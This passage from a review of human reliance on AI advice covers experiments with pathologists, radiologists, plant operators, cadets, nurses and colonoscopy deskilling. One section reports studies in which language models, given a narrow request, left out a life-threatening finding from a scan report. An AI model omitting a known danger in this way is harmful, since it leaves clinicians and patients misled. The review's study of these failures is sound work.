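This 7% is a share of all 560 judgements, including those where the AI was right and those where the specialist had been wrong from the start. Bad advice could not have overturned a correct judgement in either case, so the figure doesn't measure how often people follow wrong advice. If the AI was on the wrong side of the line in a quarter of the 560 cases, and the specialists had judged 80% of these correctly on their own, there would be 112 correct judgements for bad advice to overturn, and 38 changes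 would be 34% of them. However, visual estimates vary from day to day, so some specialists would have crossed the line in the second round even without the AI. A group that did both rounds unaided would show how many.

The AI also improved the estimates on average. The mean distance from the true value fell from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7 without time pressure, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with the countdown. The same advice could still reverse more correct judgements than it repaired because the average reflects every point of improvement, while the criterion for DNA sequencing depends only on which side of 25% the estimate falls. A system can therefore make specialists more accurate overall and still lead to worse decisions on cases near the threshold.

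#### How far they moved towards the AI

The researchers also measured how far each specialist moved from the unaided estimate towards the AI's. With I for the first estimate, A for the AI's and F for the final one, the measure is

reliance = |F − I| / (|F − A| + |F − I|).

The measure is 0 if the specialist ignores the AI and 1 if the specialist adopts its number. Someone who first says 20%, sees the AI's estimate of 40% and settles on 30% scores 0.5. The average was 0.51, which is not in itself a sign of bias, since splitting the difference is sensible when the second opinion is independent and about as good as one's own. More worryingly, the specialists also moved towards the AI's estimate when it was poor, although they moved less.

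Under time pressure the average rose from 0.48 to 0.54, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. The number of overturned correct judgements was 19 in both conditions. Those made under the countdown were further from the true value, 27.8 points against 19.4, but this difference could be due to chance because there were only 19 cases in each condition and they varied widely. The countdown is also an imperfect substitute for real time pressure, which in pathology usually comes from the number of cases waiting.

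More experienced specialists relied on the AI less. The statistical model predicts a score 0.18 lower for someone with more than 15 years in the field than for someone with less than five, though only two participants had less than five years. Specialists who felt confident with the AI's help relied on it more. Rosbach and colleagues suggest that confidence may increase dependence, but agreeing with the AI could also have made the specialists confident.

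### Radiologists reading mammograms

In an earlier, much-cited study, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) tested 27 radiologists reading mammograms (breast X-rays) with a simulated AI, whose suggestions and mistakes the researchers had created. In the reading experiments that Sánchez reviews, accuracy fell sharply when the AI's suggestions were wrong or it missed a cancer.

The sharp fall in accuracy in the mammography study is compatible with the 7% rate in the pathology study because they measure different things. The mammography result compares accuracy under right and wrong suggestions, so it includes the benefit of correct advice, as does the result from Qazi and colleagues. The pathology rate is the share of all judgements that went from right to wrong. A simulated AI can make mistakes that no real one would. If a real system tends to fail on faint or ambiguous findings, an experiment in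 which a simulated one misjudges an obvious finding is weak evidence of how radiologists would act at work.

The MASAI trial, which Sánchez summarises, tested a real and mostly right AI in Swedish breast screening. It randomly assigned 105,934 women to have their mammograms read either with AI support or by two radiologists in the standard way. With AI support, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading, and had 44% less reading to do. The number of cancers that surfaced between screening rounds did not increase. If the radiologists over-relied on the AI, the harm was too small to cancel its benefits. These results do not show how often radiologists accepted the AI's mistakes, and they would not apply on a day when the software malfunctioned.

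### A simulated formaldehyde plant

Plant operators must judge advice while the process is changing, whereas a patient's condition usually stays the same while the doctor thinks. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Managing the unexpected*, using a simulated plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol. Their 92 participants were mainly master's students in chemical engineering, with an average age of 25.

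The researchers divided the participants into four groups of 23 and gave each group one more form of support than the last. The first group had an unfiltered alarm system, and the second had one that filtered out less critical alarms. The third could also read the procedures on screen instead of on paper, and the fourth also had AI support. The AI detected a fault early, described its likely consequences and listed the recovery steps more briefly than the full procedure did.

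Every participant faced three faults. In the simplest, the automatic pressure control of the methanol tank failed and the operator had to adjust the nitrogen flow by hand. In the second, the main nitrogen supply failed and the operator had to switch to a slow backup while regulating a pump. In the third, a cooling failure set off a flood of alarms, and the operator had to keep the reactor from overheating for 18 minutes until a colleague in the field could repair the fault.

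The analysis covered 87 participants. In the first two scenarios, which involved easier faults, those with the AI reacted and recovered faster than those with on-screen procedures alone, and they set off fewer alarms. In the second, they also made more accurate adjustments. In the third, which was harder, they acknowledged more alarms but did no better on any other measure. The rate of failed recoveries did not differ significantly in any scenario, so there is no good evidence that the AI helped people prevent an accident in the third.

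Filtering the alarms may have had more effect in the hard scenario, where the second group failed less often than the first. But the researchers made about 30 comparisons between these two groups, so one or two would probably look significant by chance.

Amazu and colleagues did not report planting wrong advice, so their experiment measures the benefit of correct AI advice, not over-reliance. In the simplest scenario, however, participants with the AI opened fewer of the full procedures, which saved time because the advice was right. If the AI had named the wrong fault, they would have been less likely to open the document that could have revealed the mistake.

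The same simulator would suit a test with deliberately wrong advice. In a companion paper, *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024), the support panel displays the root cause of a predicted failure before any alarm sounds, and participants who agree must acknowledge the suggestion before following it. Researchers could therefore record when someone accepted a false diagnosis and what they had looked at beforehand.

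Experiments with students, however, cannot show how a long career in a control room affects reliance on AI advice. *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* describes an experiment designed for people with substantial experience of running power grids. The setting is a replica control room at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States, with 16 operator consoles and a wall of 40 monitors. A program recommends actions while the participant works out how losing a line or a generator would affect the grid. Because of COVID restrictions, the researchers tested individuals instead of teams, so participants had no colleague who might question a bad recommendation.

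### West Point cadets and the general public

Armies increasingly use software to help identify targets. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries. To make the groups similar, they included only members of the public who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The cadets did the experiment in May 2025, and the public had done the same one in 2022.

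Participants saw an aircraft for 7 or 10 seconds and decided from its wings and tail whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy's. They then received a recommendation from either an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation was right and whether the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in training. Each participant did ten rounds. The main results come from the first five, in which a careful observer could tell the answer from the image alone.

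Kahn and colleagues report that cadets changed a correct answer to follow wrong AI advice in 3.9% of rounds, compared with 9.0% for the public. As in the pathology study, these are percentages of all rounds, including those in which the advice was right. For rounds with wrong AI advice, they use a statistical model to estimate rates of 8.3% for cadets (95% interval 4.4 to 12.1) and 18.2% for the public (15.0 to 21.3).

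Cadets also changed their answers more often when the adviser was described as well tested (8.5% of cases) than when it was described as still in training (4.6%). Members of the public made almost no distinction between the two.

#### Why the cadets did better

The researchers suggest that military training and familiarity with AI made the cadets more careful, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. A simpler explanation is that the public had more reason to take advice because they were less able to identify the aircraft themselves. In practice rounds without time pressure, the cadets identified 77% of the aircraft correctly and the public 52%, which is about what guessing would achieve. The difference remains after the statistical model adjusts for practice scores, but five practice rounds give only a rough measure of skill. The groups also differed in nationality and took part three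 years apart, and AI tools spread rapidly in between. The cadets were still students and may behave differently once they have served as officers.

#### Counting under-reliance

The researchers also measured under-reliance, which they call algorithm aversion. They report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of rounds and members of the public did so in 45.1%. They conclude that both groups were far more likely to reject good advice than to follow bad advice.

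The counts do not support this conclusion. According to the paper, the analysis covers only rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. But 236 cadets each did five easy rounds, and four of the nine conditions included AI advice, which would produce about 524 rounds with AI advice of any kind. The analysis includes 516, so it seems to include rounds in which the cadet and the AI already agreed. About half of the 516 had correct advice, and the paper counts 229 of those as rejections. If all of these were real rejections, the cadets' first answers would have been wrong in more than 80% of the rounds with correct advice, although they had been right 77% of the time in practice. In most of the supposed rejections, the cadet probably already had the right answer and had no reason to change it.

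The true rate of under-reliance could still be high. Rosbach and colleagues also observed that pathologists were reluctant to accept suggestions that contradicted their first judgement, whether or not the AI was right. But we cannot conclude from the West Point figures that under-reliance is the more common problem. The figures for wrong advice are more trustworthy, because participants could change to the AI's wrong answer only after first giving the right one.

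#### AI or human adviser

Unlike the Qazi trial, this experiment compared AI advice with human advice. Cadets changed their answer in 6.5% of cases when the advice came from an AI and 6.1% when it came from a human analyst. For the public, the figures were 12.1% and 11.1%. Neither difference was statistically significant. This supports Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu's objection, as it suggests that people followed the advice because they had been given advice, not because it came from an AI.

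The Greek teachers in the previous section, by contrast, deferred more to a harsh grade when it came with an AI label. The label's effect may depend on the task. Aircraft identification takes seconds and leaves little time to think about the adviser, while a physician reading a fluent page of reasoning may form an opinion of who or what wrote it.

### Are experts less affected?

Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, offer an explanation for the conflicting results. Of the experiments they reviewed with AI systems that support data analysis, nine found automation bias and four did not. Five of the nine used crowd workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, who had no stake in their tasks, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. Two others used people with relevant training but gave them work unlike their own.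 For example, medical students labelled articles by topic. The evidence was "much weaker" where experts did a task from their own job, as they did in all four studies that found no bias.

Crowd workers plausibly follow wrong AI advice because accepting it is the quickest way to finish, and they earn more by finishing quickly. If this causes most of the bias in the literature, warnings that professionals blindly follow AI are based largely on experiments with people who did not care about the answer.

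The survey's results call for caution because it counts studies that did or did not report an effect without weighing them by size. Experts are hard to recruit, so experiments with them tend to be small and can miss a moderate effect. The tally is also imprecise, since the three groups of studies that found bias add up to ten, not nine. The studies also differed in more than motivation. Many of those that found bias asked people to predict the future, which is harder than judging something already in the data. Ziadeh and Knoche acknowledge that this difficulty may also have increased reliance on the AI.

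The trials with physicians and pathologists are hard to reconcile with the strong claim that the bias nearly disappears when experts do their real work. Diagnosing a written case is close to what physicians do, and the physicians in Pakistan lost about 14 points. The pathologists did a routine task in an interface similar to the one they use at work, and gave up 38 correct judgements. The weaker claim that experts follow wrong advice less often than laypeople fits the evidence better. More experienced pathologists relied less on the AI, and the cadets, who were better at the task than the public, followed less than half as much wrong advice as the public did.

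The disagreement is partly about why expertise would protect people from wrong advice. If experts resist it because they care more about the task, an expert who stops caring will become as gullible as a crowd worker. If they resist it because they know more, they are protected only when their knowledge shows that the advice is wrong. Beck and colleagues' results suggest that knowledge matters, since people who did not know the reporting rules could not spot the errors that broke them. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to give experts and novices the same task with the same errors, and pay some members of each group enough to make them care.

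Experience gives a plant limited protection. A waterworks operator may recognize from experience that a dose of 1.9 is too low in a storm, but not that an intruder has falsified the readings.

### Stakes, shifts and error rates

Apart from the screening trial, these experiments put no patient, plant or aircraft at risk. Real stakes could make people more careful, but could also make them defer more to the AI if they expect to be blamed for overruling a system that turns out to be right. An experiment with invented cases cannot show which effect is stronger.

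The conditions also differed from a working day, as the table shows.

| Study | Participants | How often the AI was wrong | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qazi and colleagues | 44 physicians | Three of six cases in one group, none in the other | 75 minutes for six cases |
| Rosbach and colleagues | 28 pathology specialists | Substantial errors on about half of the images | 10 seconds per image in half of the cases |
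| Kahn and colleagues | 236 cadets, 702 members of the public | About half of the recommendations | 7 or 10 seconds per aircraft |
| Amazu and colleagues | 92 people, mainly students | No planted errors reported | 18 minutes in the hardest scenario |

All of these sessions were shorter than a night shift, and every participant had something to do from the first minute, whereas Bainbridge was concerned about operators who watch a quiet display for hours. The participants also knew that researchers were watching how they used the advice, which may have made them check it more than they would late in a night shift.

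The error rates are probably the least realistic feature of these experiments. A hospital or waterworks would soon stop using an AI that gave wrong advice half of the time. If people check less when errors are rare, as Bainbridge expected, the experiments underestimate the share of errors that people would fail to catch. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that participants made significantly more automation bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. However, the experiments may exaggerate the danger if their frequent errors are of a kind that a working system rarely makes.

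One practical reason for using so many errors is that researchers need perhaps 20 wrong recommendations to estimate how often one operator follows wrong advice. This takes 40 decisions if the AI errs half of the time, but 2,000 if it errs once in a hundred. The operator in the invented waterworks, who receives four recommendations in a 12-hour shift, would need 500 shifts to make 2,000 decisions.

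## Experiments on how people misread alarms, scores and explanations

In the experiments with planted errors, some people followed advice that was wrong. A misreading can do damage even when the output is correct, as on the second night at the invented waterworks, when the operator thought the risk score covered the probe.

Researchers have studied four misreadings: treating a score as the probability of danger, a lack of warnings as a sign of safety, an explanation as proof, and fluent text as a sign of knowledge. They rarely ask participants directly what they think an output means. Instead, they usually infer it from participants' decisions, so it is often hard to distinguish misreading from over-reliance.

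### What an alarm is worth

The usual figures for a detector are the share of faults it catches and the share of healthy checks on which it goes off, but an operator who hears the alarm needs to know the chance that a fault is present. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (Von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with breast cancer screening. A mammogram detects 80% of cancers and correctly clears 90% of healthy women, but only 1% of the women screened have cancer, so about 7% of those who test positive have it. Even physicians have mistakenly put the chance of cancer after a positive test at 80%.

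The earlier example of a rare fault assumed a detector that never misses one. Suppose instead that it catches 99% of faults and goes off on 2% of fault-free checks, and that a fault is present in 1 of 1,000 checks. In 100,000 checks there will be 100 faults, and the detector will catch 99 of them. It will also go off on 1,998 of the 99,900 fault-free checks. Of the 2,097 alarms, 99 are real, or about 4.7%, and a fault is present in one of the 97,903 checks without an alarm.

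With p for the fault rate, s for the share of faults caught and f for the share of healthy checks with a false alarm, the general formulas are

chance of a fault after an alarm = ps / [ps + (1 − p)f]

chance of a fault after silence = p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − f)].

The table applies them to some variations on the same detector.

| Situation | Fault rate | Faults caught | False alarms | An alarm is right | Silence is wrong |
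|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary nights | 1 in 1,000 | 99% | 2% | 4.7% | 1 in 98,000 |
| Storm nights | 1 in 20 | 99% | 2% | 72% | 1 in 1,900 |
| Less sensitive setting | 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 0.2% | 31% | 1 in 10,000 |
| A tenth of faults unfamiliar to the detector | 1 in 1,000 | 89% | 2% | 4.3% | 1 in 9,200 |

An alarm that is right 4.7% of the time is still informative, because a fault is 47 times as likely after the alarm as before it. That justifies a hand test, though probably not a shutdown. On a storm night, when faults are more common, the same alarm might justify a shutdown. An operator who has learned what the alarm means on ordinary nights will misread it during a storm.

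### Scores from a model with a different past

A confidence score appears to include this arithmetic already. According to *Beyond Predictions* (2025), a neural network's score typically comes from its last layer, which divides 100% among the possible answers. The score depends on the model's internal calculations and on the mix of cases in the training data.

Suppose engineers have few examples of faults and train a detector on equal numbers of faulty and healthy readings. For that mix, a score of 0.90 may correctly indicate that a fault is nine times as likely as no fault. But in the plant, healthy readings outnumber faulty ones 999 to 1. The odds of a fault are then 9 to 999, so a score of 0.90 corresponds to a probability of about 0.9%. Engineers can correct for this if they know the plant's fault rate, but an operator can't see from the screen whether they did.

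Von Felten and colleagues tested how a skewed training set affects the people who use the model. They recruited 46 people in the United Kingdom to diagnose 120 invented patients as having a cold, influenza or dengue fever. The instructions described dengue as "very rare" in Europe. Half of the advice participants received came from a model trained on equal numbers of cases of each disease, and the other half came from a model whose training cases were about 90% dengue. The researchers picked the patients so that each model was right exactly half of the time.

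Advice from the balanced model lowered the odds that participants would choose dengue over a cold by about 21%, while advice from the skewed model raised them by about 58%. With the skewed model, participants also chose dengue more often as the session went on, even in the answers they gave before seeing the advice. This last result comes from an analysis the researchers added after planning the study, and the sample is small.

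When participants had started with a wrong answer and the skewed model offered the right one, they switched only 12% of the time, compared with 55% for the balanced model. They seem to have noticed that something was off and still absorbed some of the skewed model's picture of how common dengue is. They had also made poor use of the stated rarity before receiving any advice, giving about 63 dengue answers for every 100 colds. The researchers count this as taking the rarity into account, but that ratio is high for a disease with six locally acquired cases in Europe.

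Von Felten and colleagues described rarity in words so that participants would not have to do arithmetic. Other researchers have proposed stating risks as counts, such as "one in 1,000", as in the alarm calculation above.

### Alarms that people stop answering

If the detector checks the waterworks once an hour, it will raise a false alarm about every two days and a true one about every six weeks. There is a 38% chance that the first 20 alarms an operator hears are all false, in which case the operator learns to treat alarms as meaningless.

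Suppose the operator answers half of the alarms and cannot tell which are real. The detector still catches 99% of the faults, but the detector and operator together catch only 49.5%. A test of the detector alone would not reveal the loss.

Hospitals have a similar problem with alerts for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *Transforming clinical data into wisdom*, an article for nurse leaders, describes nurses tiring of alerts that interrupt them for many patients who are clearly not at risk. The article describes practice and does not report an experiment, so it does not show how many true alerts nurses ignore as a result.

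Raising the threshold, as in the third row of the table, makes each alarm more likely to be real, but the detector then misses ten faults per 100,000 checks instead of one. Which setting is safer depends on how people respond. If operators answered every alarm when 31% were real, but only half of them when 4.7% were real, they would respond to 90% of faults with the higher threshold and 49.5% with the lower one.

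### Silence as an all-clear

In theory, the detector's silence is much more reliable than its alarms, since it is wrong only once in 98,000 checks. But that figure holds only for faults like those in the test that produced the detector's 99%. Software trained on chlorine readings with no examples of fouling cannot distinguish a fouled probe that still reads 0.5 from a healthy one.

The last row of the table assumes that a tenth of all faults are unfamiliar and that the detector reacts to them 2% of the time, the same rate as for a healthy plant. Silence is then wrong more than ten times as often. Silence carries no information about whether an unfamiliar fault is present, because the detector stays silent 98% of the time either way. The true share of unfamiliar faults could be much smaller or larger than a tenth, and it can't be determined from the training data.

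The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) traces this problem to a difference in method. Most machine learning starts from existing data, while safety engineers specify in advance what data they need. A safety engineer would list fouled probes as a hazard before training began, then either collect examples or tell operators that the score does not cover them.

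### Hazards that nobody asked about

A language model can also omit a danger that it is able to report, because the user asked about something else. In *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, Shin (2026) generated 64 written descriptions of chest scans from templates. Each included a lung nodule and an unrelated, life-threatening finding, such as trapped air pressing on the lung. When asked to report all significant findings, four models mentioned the life-threatening one nearly every time. When asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, GPT-4o mentioned it in 8% of cases, GPT-4o mini in 9%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 48% and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 53%.

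These reports answered the narrow request well. The models completed the nodule work-up in 91% of cases, so they would have scored well on a test of that task alone. A doctor who mistakes such a report for a full reading of the scan would conclude that the nodule is the only problem.

Another of the instructions told the models to mention nothing except the nodule, and all four obeyed every time. Those omissions can fairly be put down to following instructions. That explanation is less convincing for the ordinary work-up request, which did not tell them to leave anything out. Shin also points out that people miss things under narrow instructions. In an earlier experiment by other researchers, 83% of radiologists searching a scan for nodules failed to report a picture of a gorilla inserted into it. Whether the omission counts as a fault or as obedience matters little to users, who are at risk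 if they don't know that a narrow question narrows the whole report.

The gap persisted in larger models, but its size varied greatly between them. On 24 of the scenarios, GPT-5 left out the danger in every usable answer to the work-up request, although only nine pairs of answers could be compared. Gemini 2.5 Pro mentioned it in at most 9% of cases. Claude Opus 4.8 mentioned it in 83% to 96%, including 96% when the instruction forbade safety warnings. Someone used to a model that mentions dangers unprompted would therefore misread a missing warning from another model as a sign of safety.

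Shin then asked a second model to check each report against the original description for critical omissions. It found every danger that the first model had left out, but also raised an alert on 3 of 24 scans without a second danger. If one scan in 100 contained such a danger, that rate would produce about 12 false alerts for each real one, which would bring back the problem of ignored alarms. But three cases are too few to estimate the rate reliably, and none of the three alerts described a made-up acute finding.

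Language models also judged whether the answers mentioned the danger, the scenarios were simpler than real scans, and no clinicians took part. The experiment is good evidence that narrow requests can lead a model to leave out a danger, but it does not measure how often readers take the omission to mean there is no danger.

### Nurses with right and wrong predictions

Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods studied how people respond to a score when the data behind it are on the same screen. In their experiment, described in Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses monitored patients remotely. Each participant went through ten cases and rated their concern about each patient from 0 to 10. Participants performed well if they gave high ratings to patients heading for an emergency and low ratings to the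 others.

Every display showed the patient's details, vital signs and laboratory results. The researchers compared four versions:

- no AI support
- a percentage from the AI for how likely the patient was to need emergency care soon
- AI annotations that marked the relevant data
- both the percentage and the annotations

Correct AI predictions improved nurses' performance by 50% to 60%. Wrong predictions sharply reduced it, by more than 100% where the algorithm was furthest off. A loss of more than 100% is possible if performance is the difference in concern between emergencies and stable patients. Suppose nurses without AI rate their concern at 7 for emergencies and 3 for stable patients, a difference of 4. A 50% gain widens the difference to 6, while a loss of more than 100% makes it negative, so the nurses worry more about stable patients than about emergencies.

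The collapse occurred even when the annotations did not support the wrong prediction. The annotations generally had very little influence on the ratings, while the percentage, shown as a solid red bar, was an "indicator that swept everything else away", as Rayo put it. One possible reason is that an annotation takes more thought to read than a bar. Some participants may also have read the percentage as a measurement of the patient, like the blood pressure next to it, when it was an algorithm's estimate from data they could already see. The ratings don't show whether participants misread the percentage in this way or simply deferred to the algorithm.

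Nearly all of the participants were students, and more experienced nurses might have spotted bad predictions more easily. But the sample was large for this kind of work; most of the laboratory's earlier studies had 20 to 30 participants.

#### Testing people and AI together

Morey and his colleagues argue that hospitals and other safety-critical organisations should not introduce an AI based only on its accuracy and a short training course. Ohio State University's *Setting New Standards for Human–AI Teaming in Safety-Critical Settings* (2025) sets out two minimum requirements for their method, Joint Activity Testing: testers must measure how people and the AI perform together, and must do so across the whole range from strong to weak AI performance.

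Testers need cases where the algorithm does well, is mediocre and is badly wrong. People then work through all of these cases with and without the AI. Comparing their results for each kind of case shows how much the AI helps or harms their work, depending on how well it performs.

A random sample of cases would hide the harm done by an AI's wrong predictions. Suppose an AI improves performance by 50% when it is right, lowers it by 100% when it is wrong, and is right 95% of the time. The average effect is a gain of 42.5%, which would look excellent in a trial. A participant who saw ten random cases would have a 60% chance of never seeing a wrong prediction. Joint testing deliberately includes the bad cases, so it measures how severe a failure would be, but an organisation needs other data to estimate how often failures will happen.

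The group has also drawn up design principles. The first is that a machine should show where it does not match the world, including mismatches its software cannot detect. At the waterworks, a display could do this by showing the time since the last hand test beside the risk score.

### Explanations that persuade

The annotations in the nursing study were meant to help people judge the prediction. A common alternative is to list which inputs pushed the model's answer up or down, and by how much. Software can calculate this by changing the inputs and recording how the output responds. The list describes how the model reached its answer, so it can be accurate even when the answer is wrong. On the third night at the waterworks, "chlorine 0.9, target 0.5" would have correctly explained why the model recommended a lower dose, but an operator would have misread it by taking it as proof that the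 water contained 0.9.

Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, tested explanations of this type on 200 people recruited online. Each participant judged whether 12 used cars were worth more than $15,000, then saw an AI's answer and could change their own. The AI was 98% accurate, but the researchers altered its inputs so that it was wrong half the time. For 102 participants, the screen also showed how features of the car had influenced the AI's answer.

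On average, participants abandoned a correct answer for the AI's wrong one on 1.0 of the 12 cars, and corrected a wrong answer with its help on 0.6. The researchers conclude that explanations can increase harmful changes, meaning those from a correct answer to a wrong one. In their statistical model, people who found the AI more transparent also trusted its competence more and held it more responsible for the outcome, and both were associated with more harmful changes. Among people who trusted the AI equally and held it equally responsible, those who found it more transparent made fewer harmful changes.

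The mechanism is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the conclusion suggests. The experiment randomly assigned only whether participants saw explanations. The correlation between seeing them and making harmful changes was 0.105, which could easily have arisen by chance in a sample of 200. Participants also rated transparency, trust and responsibility after finishing the task, so those who had gone along with the AI may have rated it more favourably because they had done so. The experiment found no sign that the explanations helped people reject wrong answers, and only weak evidence that they did harm.

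### When checking is easier than solving

Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, tested a more easily checked form of explanation. A concept bottleneck model first predicts which of a few recognisable features are present, then derives its answer from those features alone. To tell two species of sparrow apart, for example, it checks for features such as a striped chest and a white throat. A user who sees that the model has missed the stripes can correct this and see the answer change.

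After exclusions, 363 people judged whether emails were fraudulent, and 342 others identified sparrows. Each person saw ten items, and the AI got eight of them right. The table shows how often participants were right with each kind of support.

| Support | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| AI's answer only | 81% | 79% |
| Answer and features | 83% | 82% |
| Answer and features that users can correct | 83% | 83% |

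With the sparrows, participants did significantly better than unaided people only when they could see the features. About a third of those who could correct the features never did. Those who did correct them scored 86%, significantly better than the 79% scored by people who saw only the answer. Bogani and colleagues conclude that such explanations help when the task feels difficult, the features are easy to recognise and people actively use them.

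The results support this only in part. Neither study found a significant overall difference between the groups shown features and the group shown only the AI's answer. The 86% comes from people who chose to interact, and they may have been more attentive to begin with. The researchers reply that leaving out inactive participants made no difference in the email task, but attentive people may have had less to gain there because the task was familiar. The clearest protection against the AI's mistakes also appeared in the email task, which the conclusion would not predict, because features such as "time pressure" are partly a matter of opinion. When the AI misjudged an email, 68% of the participants who could see the features were right, compared with 55% of those who saw only its answer.

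Both studies fit reasonably well with a simpler rule, that an explanation helps when checking it is easier than solving the task. Someone who knows nothing about sparrows can see whether a chest has stripes, and someone who suspects an email can look for the demand the AI reported. But judging whether a list correctly shows how much mileage and brand contributed to a car's price takes the same knowledge as judging the price. Easy checking is also not enough by itself, since the Greek teachers kept unfair grades even with a checklist in front of them.

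The check also has to use information beyond the AI's own inputs, such as a hand test of the water rather than a reading from the display.

### Fluent text as knowledge

Language models usually give reasons with their answers, and readers may judge an answer by how the reasons sound. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to read a model's written explanation and estimate the probability that its answer was correct. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, all since superseded.

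To measure how well people could tell correct answers from incorrect ones, the researchers calculated how often a correct answer received a higher estimate than an incorrect one. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect judge would score 1. People scored about 0.59 to 0.60. The probabilities that the models assigned to their own answers, which participants could not see, scored 0.75 to 0.78. The models' probabilities therefore contained information about which answers were doubtful that was missing from the text.

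In another experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length and wording of the explanations. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at picking out the correct answers. They scored 0.54 at this with long explanations and 0.57 when the model gave only its answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure", a difference probably due to chance. Readers did respond sensibly to such phrases, so designers have tried confidence signals as a remedy.

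Participants also overestimated how often the models were right on multiple-choice questions. The choice of questions may explain part of this. The researchers picked questions to cover the full range of the models' confidence, so GPT-3.5 was right on 55% of them and PaLM 2 on 50%. People who expected an ordinary mix of questions would have been too optimistic even if they had interpreted every explanation perfectly. This objection doesn't apply to the finding about length, because the same questions appeared with long and short explanations.

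Few participants knew the subjects well enough to judge the content. On the multiple-choice questions where they overruled the model, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. An engineer reading about a familiar pump can rely on more than the style of the text. But help from a model can also leave people confident in their own mistakes. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), people who judged claims without help had little confidence in their answers, while those given retrieved passages or a model's explanations had an average confidence above 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1 even when they were wrong.

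## What workplaces and accident investigations show

Records of real work avoid two weaknesses of the experiments, low stakes and the presence of researchers. They have other weaknesses, because people are not randomly assigned to use AI and much of what they do with it goes unrecorded.

### Polish colonoscopies without AI

Bainbridge argued that people lose skills they no longer practise. In his review of AI in clinical reasoning, Sánchez found direct evidence of such a loss in only one study. The study concerns colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Detection software analyses the camera's video and marks suspicious spots. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. When this rate rises, fewer patients later develop or die of bowel cancer.

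*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) covers examinations that 19 experienced doctors did without AI at four Polish centres. It compares the three months before the centres introduced detection software with the three months after, when the doctors were using it in some of their other examinations. The doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations before (28.4%) and 145 of 648 after (22.4%), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5). If the software caused the drop, the doctors missed adenomas in about one in 17 unassisted patients that they would have found a few months earlier.

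Something else may have changed between the two periods. Sánchez mentions trends over time, the season and a different mix of patients. Age alone could hardly explain the result, although the odds of finding an adenoma were 3.6 times as high in patients aged 60 or over as in younger ones, according to the medical news site HMP Global Learning Network. If half of the patients were 60 or over at first, that share would have had to fall to about a quarter to produce it. After Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower in the later period.

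Selection bias is harder to rule out. Once the centres had the software, only some examinations were done without it. If doctors tended to use it for patients who seemed likely to have adenomas for reasons other than age and sex, the patients examined without it would have had fewer adenomas to find.

The interval is also about as narrow as it would be if 1,443 different doctors had each done one examination. If a few of the 19 doctors got much worse while others improved, the average effect on doctors in general is less certain than it looks.

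### Norwegian doctors after the AI was gone

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics before they had detection software, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The analysis covers 5,013 colonoscopies between November 2021 and June 2025. The researchers counted the procedures in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more, a measure that needs no laboratory result.

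| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removal | Odds ratio, after against before (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with 100 to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% | 1.03 (0.79 to 1.34) |
| Six with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% | 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12) |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps while they had the software. After its removal, the odds ratio, which allows for differences between doctors, shows practically no change from before they had it. Their raw rate still looks higher, mostly because the three doctors who had started with the lowest rates did only 56 of the 476 examinations in the last phase.

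This does not refute the Polish result, because Pedersen and colleagues tested doctors who no longer had the software, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other patients. The Norwegian team suggests that a loss of skill may fade once people work unaided again. Even a temporary loss would matter in a plant or hospital, because the person who has to take over when the software fails has been using it until that moment.

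The Norwegian trial could also have missed a real loss. For the experienced doctors, the lower end of the interval corresponds to a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, which is almost as large as the Polish one. These doctors found no more polyps with the software than without it, so they may have paid it little attention and formed few habits of relying on it. The less experienced doctors were still learning, and the skill they gained in the 17 months, on average, between their first and last phases could hide a loss.

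In a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, doctors' unassisted detection rates did not fall after the software arrived. An editorial on the study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, treats the finding as reassuring. But learning complicates this result too, because, as Pedersen and colleagues point out, doctors may improve over three years for reasons unrelated to the software.

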